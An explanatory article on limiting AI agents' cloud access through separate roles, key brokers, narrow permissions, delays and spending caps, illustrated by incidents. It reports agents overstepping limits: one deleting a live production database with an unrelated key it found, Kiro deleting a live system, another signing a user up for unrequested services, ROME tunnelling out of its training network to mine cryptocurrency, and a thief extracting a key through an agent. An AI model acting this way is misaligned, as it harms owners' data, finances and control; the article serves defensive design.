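Owners can make an agent's activity easier to see by giving the agent its own identity. AWS counts requests that arrive through its managed server for agents separately from requests people make directly, but this doesn't help if the agent uses the developer's key in a terminal. In Anthropic's setup for connecting Claude agents to AWS, the owner creates a role, which is a set of permissions that an approved user can use temporarily. The owner can reserve the role for particular agents, which Anthropic calls the strongest option. If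 an agent with its own role has only ever started one small machine, a request for five large ones stands out.

In other ways, agents are easier to deal with than thieves. An operator can switch off an agent, as the DN42 operator did after 24 hours. A thief has to be found and locked out, and the thieves of November 2025 protected their machines against deletion and created a new user to keep their access. Nothing published about the DN42 agent suggests that it did either. (ROME, which opened a tunnel out of its training network, behaved more like an intruder.)

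An agent also follows at least some of its instructions. The DN42 agent wouldn't write code in a repository without permission because its operator had told it not to. It isn't known whether the operator gave it a budget. "Ask me before spending more than $20" is worth including in any agent's instructions, but an owner can't rely on the agent to obey it as they can rely on AWS to refuse a request.

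### Who pays when the owner authorised the agent?

After the early thefts, victims could tell AWS that a stranger had started the machines. The DN42 operator, by contrast, had chosen the agent and given it the key. AWS's customer agreement makes the customer responsible in both cases, so they can differ only in how likely AWS is to forgive the charges.

AWS cut the DN42 bill by 71%, so victims of theft aren't the only customers it gives relief to. But that reduction was negotiated for a single bill, and the formal programs are narrower. Microsoft's credits for resellers cover fraud and Google's credits cover cryptomining attacks, so neither program covers an oversized network scan. If an agent mined on its owner's Google machines, as ROME did on its developers' servers, the owner would have to present evidence that their own software had attacked them to get credits.

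Some cases fall between a theft and an authorised mistake. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had changed. Posta had authorised the repair but not the services, and AWS would have trouble telling the difference because both came from software he was running.

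A thief can also give instructions to someone else's agent. The thief in METR's case asked an agent for its key, but could have asked it to rent machines instead. The owner's own agent would then have sent the requests for a stranger. Such an owner would have a better case for forgiveness than the DN42 operator had, but would probably need a record of the conversation to prove it.

According to Docker, which sells closed-off environments for running agents, Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 while working on a small bug, and customers in one of AWS's Chinese regions couldn't use a cost-reporting tool for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls". Docker argues that nobody made a slip, because Amazon had chosen to let the agent work with an engineer's full permissions. On either account, whoever set the permissions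 is responsible, and AWS would probably say the same to a customer who blamed an agent for a bill.

### Deletion and data theft

Quotas and spending caps limit only how much a key can spend. The agent that used Railway's interface did its damage without running up a bill.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment for a company called PocketOS when it found that some credentials didn't match. According to founder Jer Crane's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an unrelated key and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds.

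Railway recovered the data. Crane wrote that the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab explains that they were just no longer visible, and that Railway keeps other copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

A narrower key would have prevented the deletion. Railway already offered keys limited to a single project or environment, but the key in this case covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway hadn't made the choice clear, so users who took the easiest path got a key with more access than they needed.

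Railway also had a delay that could have helped. When someone deleted a volume through its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but deletion requests sent by software took effect immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both. Like a quota, the delay works without anyone having to judge the key holder's intentions.

Narrow permissions matter most against data theft, because a delay can't reverse it once the thief has a copy. METR kept its keys to unreleased models separate from its ordinary keys and let fewer people use them. The researcher whose machine the thief broke into had no access to those keys, so the thief got only a key to public models.

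### Keeping the key out of the agent's sight

A key broker is a program that holds a key and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the broker a request without a valid signature. The broker checks that the request is going to an approved address, signs it and sends it to the cloud provider. The agent gets the provider's answer without ever receiving the key.

Anthropic uses this design for Claude agents that work with AWS. A proxy signs each request as it leaves the agent's sandbox. Docker's version runs on the developer's computer, outside the small virtual machine that contains the agent. All of the agent's traffic, including requests to AWS, has to go through the broker.

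With a broker, the agent in the METR theft couldn't have revealed the key, because it would never have seen it. The thief could still have told the agent to send requests through the broker, and might have kept doing so for as long as the machine stayed open. But every request would have come from that one machine, so METR could have found the source more easily and ended the theft by shutting the machine down.

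The broker would have signed the DN42 agent's request for five large machines like any other, unless its own rules or the key's permissions forbade it. Docker suggests listing the addresses an agent may contact, but this is a crude filter for AWS because a request to list an account's machines goes to the same address as a request to start a hundred new ones. Docker's example also relies on a read-only key, which is what would stop a launch.

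Thieves can also target brokers. The AI gateways described earlier keep real keys away from applications much as brokers do, and thieves who broke into them found many keys in one place. A thief who breaks into a broker gets much less if it holds only one narrow, temporary credential.

### Seven measures against four cases

This table compares the measures in four of the cases. "Seen" marks what happened. Every other entry is a judgement about what the measure would probably have done.

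| Measure | EleKtra-Leak | METR | DN42 | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low machine quotas | smaller mining fleet | no effect, the thief used AI models | refusal of the 48-core machines | no effect, the machines were already running |
| Secret scanning with quarantine | Seen: AWS restricted the test key before the thief tried it | no effect, the key wasn't in public code | no effect, nothing leaked | no effect, no cloud key involved |
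| Bill forgiveness | possible relief for the key's owner | Seen: no bill, because the credits were free | Seen: AWS cut the bill by 71% | little or no effect, no separate bill known |
| Temporary credentials | protection from late discovery, little against a thief who needs five minutes | shorter theft, unless the thief returned for new credentials | Seen: the key was due to expire within days, too late to help | no effect |
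| Narrow permissions | no mining if the key can't start machines | Seen: access to public models only, with no limit on spending | refusal of large machines | no effect on mining |
| Launch alerts with automatic shutdown | minutes of mining instead of days | no effect without a similar alert for AI use | much smaller bill | no effect, nothing launched |
| Key broker | no key for a programmer to publish | no copied key, but possible misuse through the agent | no effect without a rule on machine size | no effect |

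The first premise fits EleKtra-Leak and DN42 best. A thief started machines in EleKtra-Leak and an agent did so in DN42, and the same two limits would have worked against both. METR needed a limit on AI use, which the company that issued the key didn't offer at the time. An alert for unusual use might have been the next best option, and METR has since set up monitoring for this.

None of the seven measures would have done much about ROME's mining. The table leaves out the firewall that caught it and the network restrictions discussed earlier because they don't involve keys.

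Unlike the other measures, forgiveness comes after the money is gone. It can make a loss bearable, but an owner can't count on it when deciding how much power to give an agent.

### What providers and governments recommend

Providers broadly agree that agents should get limited access. Anthropic tells customers to attach a least-privilege policy, and its agents receive AWS credentials that last an hour. AWS also recommends temporary credentials. Railway wants agents to connect through a server where the user chooses which projects the agents can reach.

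Abdelwahab's further claim that agents can't go rogue on that server, because it offers only a fixed set of tools, is too strong. A fixed set of tools rules out some actions, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to that project as well as the right one.

AWS's advice is somewhat inconsistent. It suggests its command-line tool for customers who want an agent to manage their resources, but when promoting its managed server, it says customers can't govern or audit what agents do from a local terminal. That is exaggerated, since AWS's log still records the requests, though the log won't reliably distinguish the developer from the agent if both use the same key.

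Ganglani objects to the way AWS lets agents open accounts. He welcomes the absence of long-lived keys but thinks the process lets an agent spend money before anyone in the company has approved it. He considers the monthly spend limit the most important protection in the process, but AWS makes it optional.

His objection is a little less urgent because, although a customer can set a spend limit only on the paid plan, AWS has no card to charge before the upgrade. The danger begins with the upgrade, which applies to all of the customer's projects at once and can't be reversed. AWS could fix this by asking for a limit on the same screen as the card number. The lowest limit it accepts is $20, which is low enough even for a hobbyist.

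The US government hasn't settled how to apply least privilege to agents, and the NIST draft mentioned at the start leaves the question open. If an owner's list of allowed actions is too strict, it will keep interrupting the agent's work, but a list that is too loose gives little protection.

Spending limits largely avoid this difficulty, because an owner can choose a maximum loss without predicting each action. The DN42 operator couldn't have known which AWS services the agent would choose for a network scan, but could have decided that indexing a hobby network wasn't worth more than $50. A limit of that size would have ruled out running five 48-core machines for a day.
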